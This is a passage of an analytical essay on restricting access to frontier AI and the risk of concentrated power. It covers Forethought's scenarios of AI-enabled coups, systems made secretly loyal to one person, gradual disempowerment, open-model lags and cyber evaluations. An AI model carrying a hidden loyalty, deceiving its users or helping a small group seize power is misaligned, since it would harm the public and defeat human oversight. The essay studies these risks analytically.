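Open models do much less to reduce differences in power. Suppose a hospital can run ten copies of a model at once and its developer can run a million. Ten may be enough for the hospital to check its own software, but the developer can check every program in the world or test thousands of ideas for the next model. The hospital depends less on the developer but is still not its equal. Computing grants would narrow the gap a little, but Konwinski's admission about budgets suggests that even a well-funded commons would remain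 far behind.

### Equal capability and equal protection

People have equal capability when they can all do the same things with AI, and equal protection when they are all equally secure against what others can do with it. People in the armed town have equal capability without much equal protection. They could have equal protection without equal capability if every building had a lock that no one could break and only a few people knew how to make.

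Buterin imagines a new virus spreading in 2042. People carry air testers that detect it, buildings filter the air, and hospitals everywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. Some people run an AI assistant on their own devices to help them choose safer venues. These technologies protect people without giving them the means to design a virus, so spreading the capability means spreading protection, and openness has few drawbacks.

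A general-purpose model is harder to share in this way, because people who use it to find flaws can exploit them as well as repair them. *Democratising AI* notes that letting anyone use some applications may bring minor benefits and large risks. In those cases, people who cannot yet defend themselves would be safer with repairs, vaccines and secure equipment than with the model.

But people who receive only protection depend on whoever provides it, and Buterin fears this kind of protector. Open models below the dangerous level would let people do much of their own work, and published repairs would let them check some of the protection they receive. A company that kept the most capable system for itself could still use it against them.

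## The danger of concentrated power

The worst thing a company or government could do with an AI system that nobody else has is take over a country. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power illegitimately, relying on AI in place of human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. Their concern is narrower than the republican one. They want to stop power from becoming so concentrated that a few people can get their way over everyone else without needing anyone's cooperation.

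### Why rulers need other people

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson explained how coups work without AI. In a military coup, officers use troops to take power abruptly. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their power one by one, as in Venezuela.

Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson argues that officers who stage a coup mainly have to convince other soldiers that they have already won. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, so most side with whoever they expect to win, which is why plotters capture radio stations. A tenth of an army can defeat the rest if the other soldiers would prefer to resist but don't know that their fellow soldiers would too.

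Coup plotters still need people's cooperation after they take power. In Ghana, officers who had taken power handed it back because people in many parts of society were unhappy with how they governed. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

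AI could remove this protection. The argument runs as follows:

1. To take or keep power, a ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse.
2. AI systems and robots may one day be able to do all of their work.
3. People can build these systems to obey one person, which nobody can do with a human army.
4. A ruler who had such systems would have little to fear from strikes, resignations or mutinies.
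5. If only a few people have the best systems, nobody else will be strong enough to stop them.

Davidson and his co-authors conclude that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy and might keep it indefinitely. The new ruler could replace the allies who helped with the coup.

The second step requires AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might surpass human experts within five or ten years, though others disagreed. The danger could arise even if an army replaced only some of its soldiers, because a few battalions have sometimes carried out a coup when other forces stayed out of it.

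### Open and hidden loyalty

Forethought calls an AI system "loyal" to a leader if it puts that person's wishes above the law and everyone else's instructions. A head of state could ask for this openly. As commander-in-chief, a president has a legitimate reason to want military robots to obey orders, and Davidson thinks current American law might allow it. In a war or other emergency, officials might rush robots into service without settling whether they should follow the president or the law when the two conflict.

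Even careful designers would find it hard to decide when a military robot should refuse an order. A robot that never questions orders can be used in a coup, but commanders may not trust one that decides for itself which orders are lawful. In a constitutional crisis, judges and politicians may disagree about what the law requires.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies would have the best opportunity to create such a system, especially if AI had replaced most of the employees who might notice. A compromised system could then help build its successors, including those a government later bought.

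Researchers have already trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but in 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought believed at the time that it would be very difficult to build a hidden loyalty into a major product without being noticed. Davidson added in the AXRP interview that an auditor might discover the loyalty years later. He also said that an army would use hundreds of different systems, many of them reviewed by outside contractors, so controlling one company's model might not be enough to control the army.

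A head of state can demand loyal robots openly, giving a lawful reason for each step and defeating opponents along the way. A company would have to keep its plan secret, which makes a company coup technically harder than an executive coup, even though the company starts with better access to the AI.

### How exclusive access could lead to a seizure of power

A small group might not need loyal systems inside the government if it alone had access to the most capable AI. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the first company to reach that point may also pull far ahead of its rivals.

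Access to powerful AI may also narrow within companies. Employees could lose access to dangerous capabilities for safety reasons, or lose their jobs to AI, while a chief executive demands unrestricted use. Outsiders might not know how capable the company's systems have become.

Companies already keep some models to themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggests several good reasons Anthropic might have for not releasing it, such as that it might be dangerous. The gap shows that the public cannot judge how capable a company's models are from the ones it sells, though a lead of this kind does not make a coup possible.

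Forethought describes several ways someone with exclusive access to powerful AI could take control of a state. For example, if an army were already largely automated, someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else might disable some of its systems and take over others. This would be easier if most of the systems ran the same software.

A company with enough robots might instead build its own armed force. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its employees and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make drones and uses them to attack the country's leaders. Today such an effort would involve too many people to stay secret.

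The political route to a coup requires the least new hardware. A head of state with exclusive access to superhuman advice could find legal loopholes, win elections by large margins and divide opponents. Cheap AI labour would also let the leader enforce neglected laws against those opponents alone. Voters and courts might not recognise the coup until the leader had removed the last effective check on their power.

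### How likely is a coup?

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some extra influence. He was less sure that anyone would attempt a coup or that one would succeed.

He illustrated the estimate with two uncertain steps, each with a chance of about 40%. Multiplying them gives

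0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

If each step had a 20% chance instead, the result would be 4%, and at 60% it would be 36%. Davidson also wondered whether he should raise his estimate because a company or a head of state could attempt the coup. No AI-enabled coup has happened, so none of these figures comes from observed cases. They are useful mainly for seeing which assumptions matter. Even a 4% chance of permanent dictatorship would justify substantial efforts to prevent it.

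### Sharing capabilities among several parties

Forethought wants companies and governments to set rules against using AI for coups and to enforce them with safeguards that even senior executives cannot bypass. No single person should control enough military AI to take power. Several independent parties should also have the capabilities and information they need to notice an attempt and stop it. How widely to share a capability depends on what it can do:

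| Capability | Who should have it or oversee it |
|---|---|
| Developing weapons | A limited group, overseen by several government bodies |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | The people who secure critical systems first, others later |
| Doing AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Planning strategy and general office work | The public where possible, otherwise many parties, including rival political parties |

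Giving everyone a system that designs weapons would help terrorists, but giving it to one person would create a very high risk of a coup. Banning its use would be safe only if nobody could evade the ban, since anyone who did would be its only user. Forethought therefore prefers a small number of trusted parties who monitor one another. By the earlier calculation, going from one holder to five adds much less risk of misuse than going from five to five thousand.

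Davidson thinks two independent companies could provide much of the benefit. They could check each other's models for hidden loyalties, or one company's system could control a military robot while the other's could shut it down. If each company had a 5% chance (an invented number) of supplying a secretly loyal system, and the chances were independent, the chance of both systems being compromised would be 0.25%. Even then, the two systems would have to serve the same person or collude to defeat the safeguard.

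However, a company that can shut down an army's robots could help a coup by disabling the forces that would resist it. Governments would have to divide control over the off-switch as carefully as control over the robots.

A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought expects them to help anyway, because someone who would seize power if it were easy might not spend years making it possible. Other powerful people would also have reason to defend the protections, since none of them could be sure of being in charge after a coup.

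Training AI systems to obey the law has a drawback too. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal rebellion. A perfectly law-abiding robot army would presumably have fought for Britain. Davidson agreed that automating an army might fix today's laws too firmly in place. Under a dictatorship, law-abiding robots could make the dictator impossible to remove.

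### One project or several?

Some American policymakers have called for a government-led AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. One central project might be safer than several competing companies if competition leads them to neglect safety. But it would also give one organisation more power than any company has now.

Davidson and Hadshar weigh these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they describe as a rough research note. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

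Merging the projects would end the race between Western companies, but it might not slow development much. Companies also compete to look responsible and expose flaws in one another's systems, and governments could regulate the worst effects of the race. The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling its computing power might give the United States a larger lead, and so more time to pause for safety work. But China could pool its own resources in response, and American politicians who had justified the project as a race might find it hard to slow down.

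A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to attack and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more valuable target. Davidson and Hadshar think centralisation is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China.

The effect on power is easier to predict. No comparable Western project would remain to expose abuses or compete for customers, and without that competition the rest of the world would probably get worse access to AI. The project and the government would also become less independent of each other. Davidson and his co-authors add in their later report that there might be nobody outside the project with the expertise to check its systems for hidden loyalties.

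Davidson and Hadshar guess that centralisation is "probably net bad", but they are very uncertain. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher, or that only a central project could keep model weights from terrorists, could reach the opposite conclusion from the same analysis.

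In 2025 Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a very well-designed central project might even reduce coup risk, because companies faced so few constraints at the time. He still thought several well-regulated companies would probably be safer. One compromise would let a central project train and test basic models while private companies adapted them and competed to sell access. But Davidson and Hadshar had seen no convincing way to stop such a project from ignoring the rules once it became powerful.

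Even if several AI projects continue, one could become much more capable than the others. Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring a leading company to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would limit its lead, but each buyer would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

The danger depends on how far the leading AI project gets ahead of its competitors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers one outcome in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government, and another in which obstacles slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

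### Did restricting Mythos help?

Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed part of Forethought's advice by putting defenders first. If the defenders repair their systems in time, a small group will find it harder to cut off power or communications during a political crisis. Google and the National Security Agency could also use Mythos, so Anthropic did not have sole access to it.

But the restriction left Anthropic to decide who should be able to prepare, so anyone planning a coup would have a reason to pressure the company or place a supporter inside it. A bank that uses Mythos to repair its software also has no role in checking whether an official or executive is misusing the same model. Forethought would include auditors and legislators from every major party to do that checking.

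The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but fears that less well-meaning companies will use it as a precedent. It also notes that under President Trump's order of 2 June, the government can screen some models for up to 30 days before release. The order came soon after the government clashed publicly with Anthropic over military use of Claude, so the government could also use a safety review to punish a company that disagreed with it.

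Restricting Mythos probably lowered the danger from outside attackers for as long as defenders used the extra time. It did little to reduce the danger from insiders, Forethought's main worry, because insiders kept their access. Mythos was far from having the combined abilities in weapons, strategy and robotics that Forethought's scenarios require. Even so, companies and governments that want outsiders to monitor how insiders use much stronger systems would find it easier to establish this monitoring before those systems exist.

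### Losing control without a coup

People could also lose control of their governments without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, markets and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, such as by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to function. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

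In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of national output, and consumer spending for about 70%. Companies have to make things that people want partly because people earn enough to buy them. If AI did most of the work, wages would fall as a share of the economy. Unless people received money in some other way, they would then have less influence over what companies made.

Governments would change too, since an AI-powered state might not need its citizens' taxes or military service. A state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has reasons to educate its people and give them political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can become less responsive to them. The comparison is not exact, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but Norway already had strong democratic institutions.

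People as a whole could lose influence even if nobody wanted that and each AI system did what its owner asked. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that keeps human commanders may fear one that does not.

If AI takes most jobs, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but people would depend on the government for their living when it no longer needed their taxes. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain prosperous and keep voting, but their votes change little. In the worst case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

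Wider access to AI would help with only part of this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI delegates could represent people's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for humans. But a thousand companies competing on equal terms might replace their workers as thoroughly as one monopoly would. Requiring human oversight or taxing AI revenue could slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because countries that adopt them may fall behind. They say that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan to prevent the outcome.

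*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, or a crisis led people to act while governments still needed them, the process might stop. Each step in these scenarios is plausible, but disempowerment would be permanent only if people reversed none of them in time.

### When concentration becomes extreme

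In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

A company that earns enormous profits from AI does not meet this definition if governments can still tax it or break it up. Neither does a coup that collapses after a week. Slow disempowerment with nobody in charge also seems to fall outside the definition, because no person or group has gained the power that people have lost.

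Restricting access to models is only one way that power could become extremely concentrated. Stead and Hobbs also consider control of hardware, noting that NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. They add that a developer could let everyone use its systems but capture almost all of the economic benefit. Giving everyone access would then do little to prevent unequal power.

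### How this differs from non-domination

Stead and Hobbs's requirement that nobody can contest or reverse the power sounds republican, but they also require that its holders use it against most people, which Pettit does not.

| | Non-domination | Preventing concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers concern | Uncontrolled power over someone's choices, even if unused | A few people's ability to overpower most others, especially if they could make it permanent |
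| Whose power counts | Anyone's, including an employer's or a supplier's | Mainly that of AI company leaders, heads of state and military commanders |
| Whether good intentions help | They may prevent harm, but they do not make anyone free | They lower the risk, but may change or disappear with the next leader |
| What counts as success | Nobody depends on another's goodwill in basic choices | No small group can seize or entrench control |
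| What access policy follows | Alternatives, notice and appeals for users | Several independent holders and overseers, with wide access where it is safe |

Forethought weighs how likely an abuse is and how much harm it would do, so its reasoning is closer to Carter and Kramer's than to Pettit's. The two approaches still lead to the same conclusion in many important cases.

Suppose one company has a model that can do in a week what its rivals' models do in a year, and courts, ministries and the army come to rely on it. A republican would object that these institutions depend on the company's goodwill and cannot easily switch to another supplier. Forethought would worry that an executive could use the model to take power. Neither would accept the executive's good character as a sufficient safeguard, and both would want to narrow the gap between the company and its rivals or divide control of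 the model.

Now suppose the company is one of six with comparable models, and its contract lets it close any account without giving a reason. The contract is lawful, and in ten years the company has closed only criminals' accounts. A hospital that relies on the company's model would need months to switch to another. A republican would say the company dominates the hospital during those months, and would want someone outside the company to hear appeals.

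People mainly worried about coups would consider an AI company's power to cut off customers a minor concern, since closing a hospital's account would bring nobody much closer to ruling the country. They might even want the company to keep this power so that it can cut off an official who is using AI to plan a coup. Allowing an appeal after the cutoff could satisfy both them and republicans, but only republicans have a strong reason to insist on one for every hospital.

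## Do gaps in access become gaps in power?

If a capability reaches everyone within a few months, restricting it does little harm, and any power it gives its holders is short-lived. If a lead lasts or grows, the people left out fall further behind, and the leaders have more time to use their advantage against others. Egalitarians and people who fear concentrated power would then both be right to worry. So it matters how soon other people get systems as good as the leaders', and how much power the leaders can gain in the meantime.

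### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It used this index to measure how far behind, in time, the best open-weight model was from the best model of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average lag was four months, up from three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

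The scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It used a generous standard, counting an open model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of these samples. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the older model's, the lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from that November (153.5). On average, open models trailed by 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

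Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the index cannot include them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies' servers, which may not run the open models at their best.

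*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares Chinese open models with earlier closed ones on computer security, where the restrictions have been tightest. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works, GLM-5.2 from June did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier.

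These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

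Other tests suggest that open models had not repeated them by the summer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, according to its *Open-weight models* page.

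Some published estimates of the gap are much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between Chinese and US models fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. It was around 3% by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), though that article is from China Daily, which the Chinese state owns.

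Percentages like these depend heavily on how hard the tests are. A test that every model can pass shows no gap, even if the models are very different. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build an online coffee shop, and most produced a fully working one. A café owner who used the cheapest of these models would hardly be behind, while a security team looking for flaws in a web browser might be more than half a year behind.

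### Is the gap widening?

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open, could grow to nine months, from three to six. This projection assumes that two new obstacles will remain. The US government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. American developers have also made it harder to distil their models, which means training rival models on their answers.

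The same article cites a widely used index by the company Artificial Analysis, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' scores, so part of this gap comes from the new tests rather than from a change in the models.

Whether the followers can keep up depends on how well they make up for having fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers three ways to overcome such a disadvantage:

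- **Inventing better methods.** Scarcity pushes small developers to be efficient, but testing new ideas takes computing too, and the richest companies can pay the most for researchers.
- **Copying the leaders' methods.** Several companies reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But a new training run might take three months, during which the leader moves on, and the leaders can also copy the followers.
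- **Distillation.** Ho thinks this could cut the computing a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold.

He concludes that companies with a tenth of the computing power probably cannot compete at the frontier, but he calls his evidence limited. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also estimates that distillation has a large effect. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports its estimate that America's sixteenfold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months if nobody distilled its models, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead.

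If this is right, restricting a model delays other people's access to it and also slows rivals in developing their own, because they cannot distil a model they cannot use. A developer that keeps its best model to a few trusted customers may therefore make everyone else take longer to catch up, even if security is its only motive. Supporters of temporary restrictions often assume that the restrictions do not affect how quickly others catch up.

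### Anthropic's forecast so far

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI took much less time, as AISI saw a comparable jump in GPT-5.5 in April. Google followed in September with Gemini 4 Argon. But these are only two competitors, both American, and both keep their models' weights private.

An open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive in early August 2026 if the lag were four months, in early November if it were seven, and in early January 2027 if it were nine. Kimi K3's results are evidence against the August date, at least for cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 was already available in August. If Epoch measured GLM-5.3's lag of six to seven months from the model's release, GLM-5.3 was about as capable as the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

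Other forecasters also expected the gap to close quickly. In June, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. Several months later, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours still expected China to have a model as good as Mythos "within months". Anthropic's forecast may still prove right, but by early December the evidence pointed to the later part of its range for models that anyone can download.

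### Who has the computing

A country that can download a good model still needs chips to run it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) examined data on large computing clusters and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. Epoch AI noted that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific computing, had only marginal shares. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to track the chips themselves. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

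Smuggling makes China's share hard to measure. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total. Epoch notes that this estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allowed at the time. A count of chips by location therefore understates what Chinese companies can use, and probably overstates what American companies use themselves.

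Ownership of AI computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These figures count each chip as a number of H100s based on its top speed, so they only roughly reflect how much work the chips can do.

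OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the best-known AI models but rent nearly all the computing they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Together with xAI, they probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, a best guess from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A cloud company could refuse to serve Anthropic, just as Anthropic can refuse to serve a hospital. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

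Stanford's report also says that the world's AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing was therefore rising, unless it was paying more for each unit than before.

### What people can afford to use

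People's use of AI depends partly on their income. In the coffee-shop test, the answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, those from Kimi K3 $11.91 and those from Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08. A poorer customer did not have to choose a Chinese model, because OpenAI's budget model cost $4.35.

Ben Cera, who runs a San Francisco startup called Polsia, moved most of its work to a MiniMax model and cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000. He told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have also adopted Chinese models, which they run on local servers. Cheap models let companies do far more with AI than they could otherwise afford, though Cera's remark suggests that some buyers still notice what they give up, and people without internet access can't use cheap or expensive models.

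An AI system can be widely used without being the most capable. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot had about 380 million monthly users in China, though ChatGPT had more than twice as many weekly users. Neither figure shows whether people used the chatbots for small tasks, such as finding recipes, or for larger ones, such as running a business.

### When the same lag means a bigger gap

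A lag that stays constant in months can still become a larger difference in what people can do. If the leader's capability doubles every D months and a follower is always L months behind, then

follower's capability ÷ leader's capability = 2^(−L/D).

Suppose we measure capability by how much useful research a system can do in a day, and the follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader's capability doubles every year, the follower has about 71% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every three months, the follower has only 25% with the same lag. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a constant lag is reassuring only if the rate of progress is constant too.

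Progress could speed up if AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. Ho points out that a company with more chips can run more copies of the best models on its own research. In April he thought the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he expected that to change within a few years. The gap could then widen even if the followers' share of the world's chips stayed the same.

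Followers can also automate their research, using models that are a few months old. Whether they keep pace depends on how much of the speed-up comes from having the best model and how much from having enough good ones. Kimi K2.6 and its successors may be good enough to run routine experiments. If so, a shortage of chips would hold their developers back more than a lack of capability.

### Does a lead bring power?

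A better model gives its holder power only if the holder can turn it into something others cannot easily match, such as money, discoveries or, in the theory of AI-enabled coups, armed force. Revenue is the clearest sign so far that this is happening. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch's report on their revenue. But much of that gap may have other causes, since most of the Chinese companies give their best models away, which makes them hard to charge for.

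The income from a lead may also be short-lived. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had taken Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion. But Anthropic can spend what it earned while it was ahead on its next model. A company can therefore grow more powerful even if it loses each lead within a year, provided it always has a new one.

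If Anthropic's report about its own protein designers is right, early access has helped some users a great deal by making parts of their work ten times faster. But those parts are only a few steps in a long process, and the resulting designs still have to go through slow clinical trials.

For ordinary businesses, AI has changed results less than it has changed activity. In research described by MIT Sloan in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. One likely explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade someone to use it. In November, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's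 index.

These findings count against the idea that a company gains power in proportion to its model's score, but they are weaker evidence about extreme cases. An average across many programmers is a poor guide to what happens when one developer automates its own research, and a model that fails as an office worker may still find software flaws faster than any person. Where AI is a positional good, as in trading or attacking computers, a slight lead may be enough to win.

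A country might also gain more from using a good model everywhere than from having the best one. Chan testified to a US House committee in April that China's best models were several months or more behind America's. He also described national programmes to bring AI into Chinese factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, warns that people often mistake Chinese plans like these for achievements. She also argues that China's electricity generation, about twice that of the United States, does not make up for its lack of advanced chips.

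Qian writes mainly about influence that benchmarks do not measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. China therefore affects what American companies feel able to do, even though its models are months behind. Brazil or Kenya could buy the same subscriptions as an American company and still have no such influence. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wants tighter export controls to protect America's lead, which would also weaken Anthropic's competitors.

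### What would settle the question

The lag in capability is the easier part to test. AISI could run each new open model on the networks where it tested Mythos Preview. If one matches Mythos Preview by June 2027, restricting Mythos Preview will have delayed wide access to its capabilities by about a year, and Anthropic's forecast will have been right about open models as well as its closest rivals. If none does, the leaders' advantage is lasting longer than the companies expected.

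To learn whether leads compound, researchers would need to track the lag on private tests over several years and compare it with the share of research that AI does inside each company. If the lag stayed at six months while that share rose from a quarter to most of the work, that would be evidence against a runaway lead, but only if progress had not also sped up. The companies would also have to let an independent body test the models they keep for themselves, because otherwise a lab could be a year ahead while every public chart showed a four-month lead.

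The effect of access on power is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare the organisations that Anthropic admitted to Mythos in the spring with those it added in June. But Anthropic chose the first group partly for its importance, and large technology firms would probably have done better than a water company even without early access. A lottery for early access among similar hospitals or software firms would be a fairer test. Researchers could compare the two groups' security breaches, costs and market shares a year after the losers got the same model. If the winners were still ahead, even a short delay in access would have produced a lasting advantage.

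## Does wider access help attackers more than defenders?

Delaying access to an AI system disadvantages everyone who has to wait. For a dangerous capability, the delay is justified only if the system would help attackers more than defenders in the meantime. Supporters of open release think defenders can keep up once everyone has the same tools. Researchers have tested parts of both claims in computer security, biology and persuasion, and the results differ by field.

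### Computer security

By 22 May, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. Anthropic had searched more than 1,000 of these projects. Together with six outside security firms, it checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, though many of the reports were recent and the count probably missed some patches. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.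 Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding to an already overloaded system.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2,100 may include minor flaws. But they suggest that access helps defence most when users can change the code themselves, rather than only report flaws, which adds to a volunteer's queue.

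The best public evidence on attack comes from the simulated company networks on which AISI also tested open models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. However, the later version was also the first model to complete a second network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

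These networks were easier targets than many real ones because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. A rural hospital with old software and no security staff probably resembles the simulation more closely than a large bank does. The results therefore apply most directly to the organisations that were least likely to get early access.

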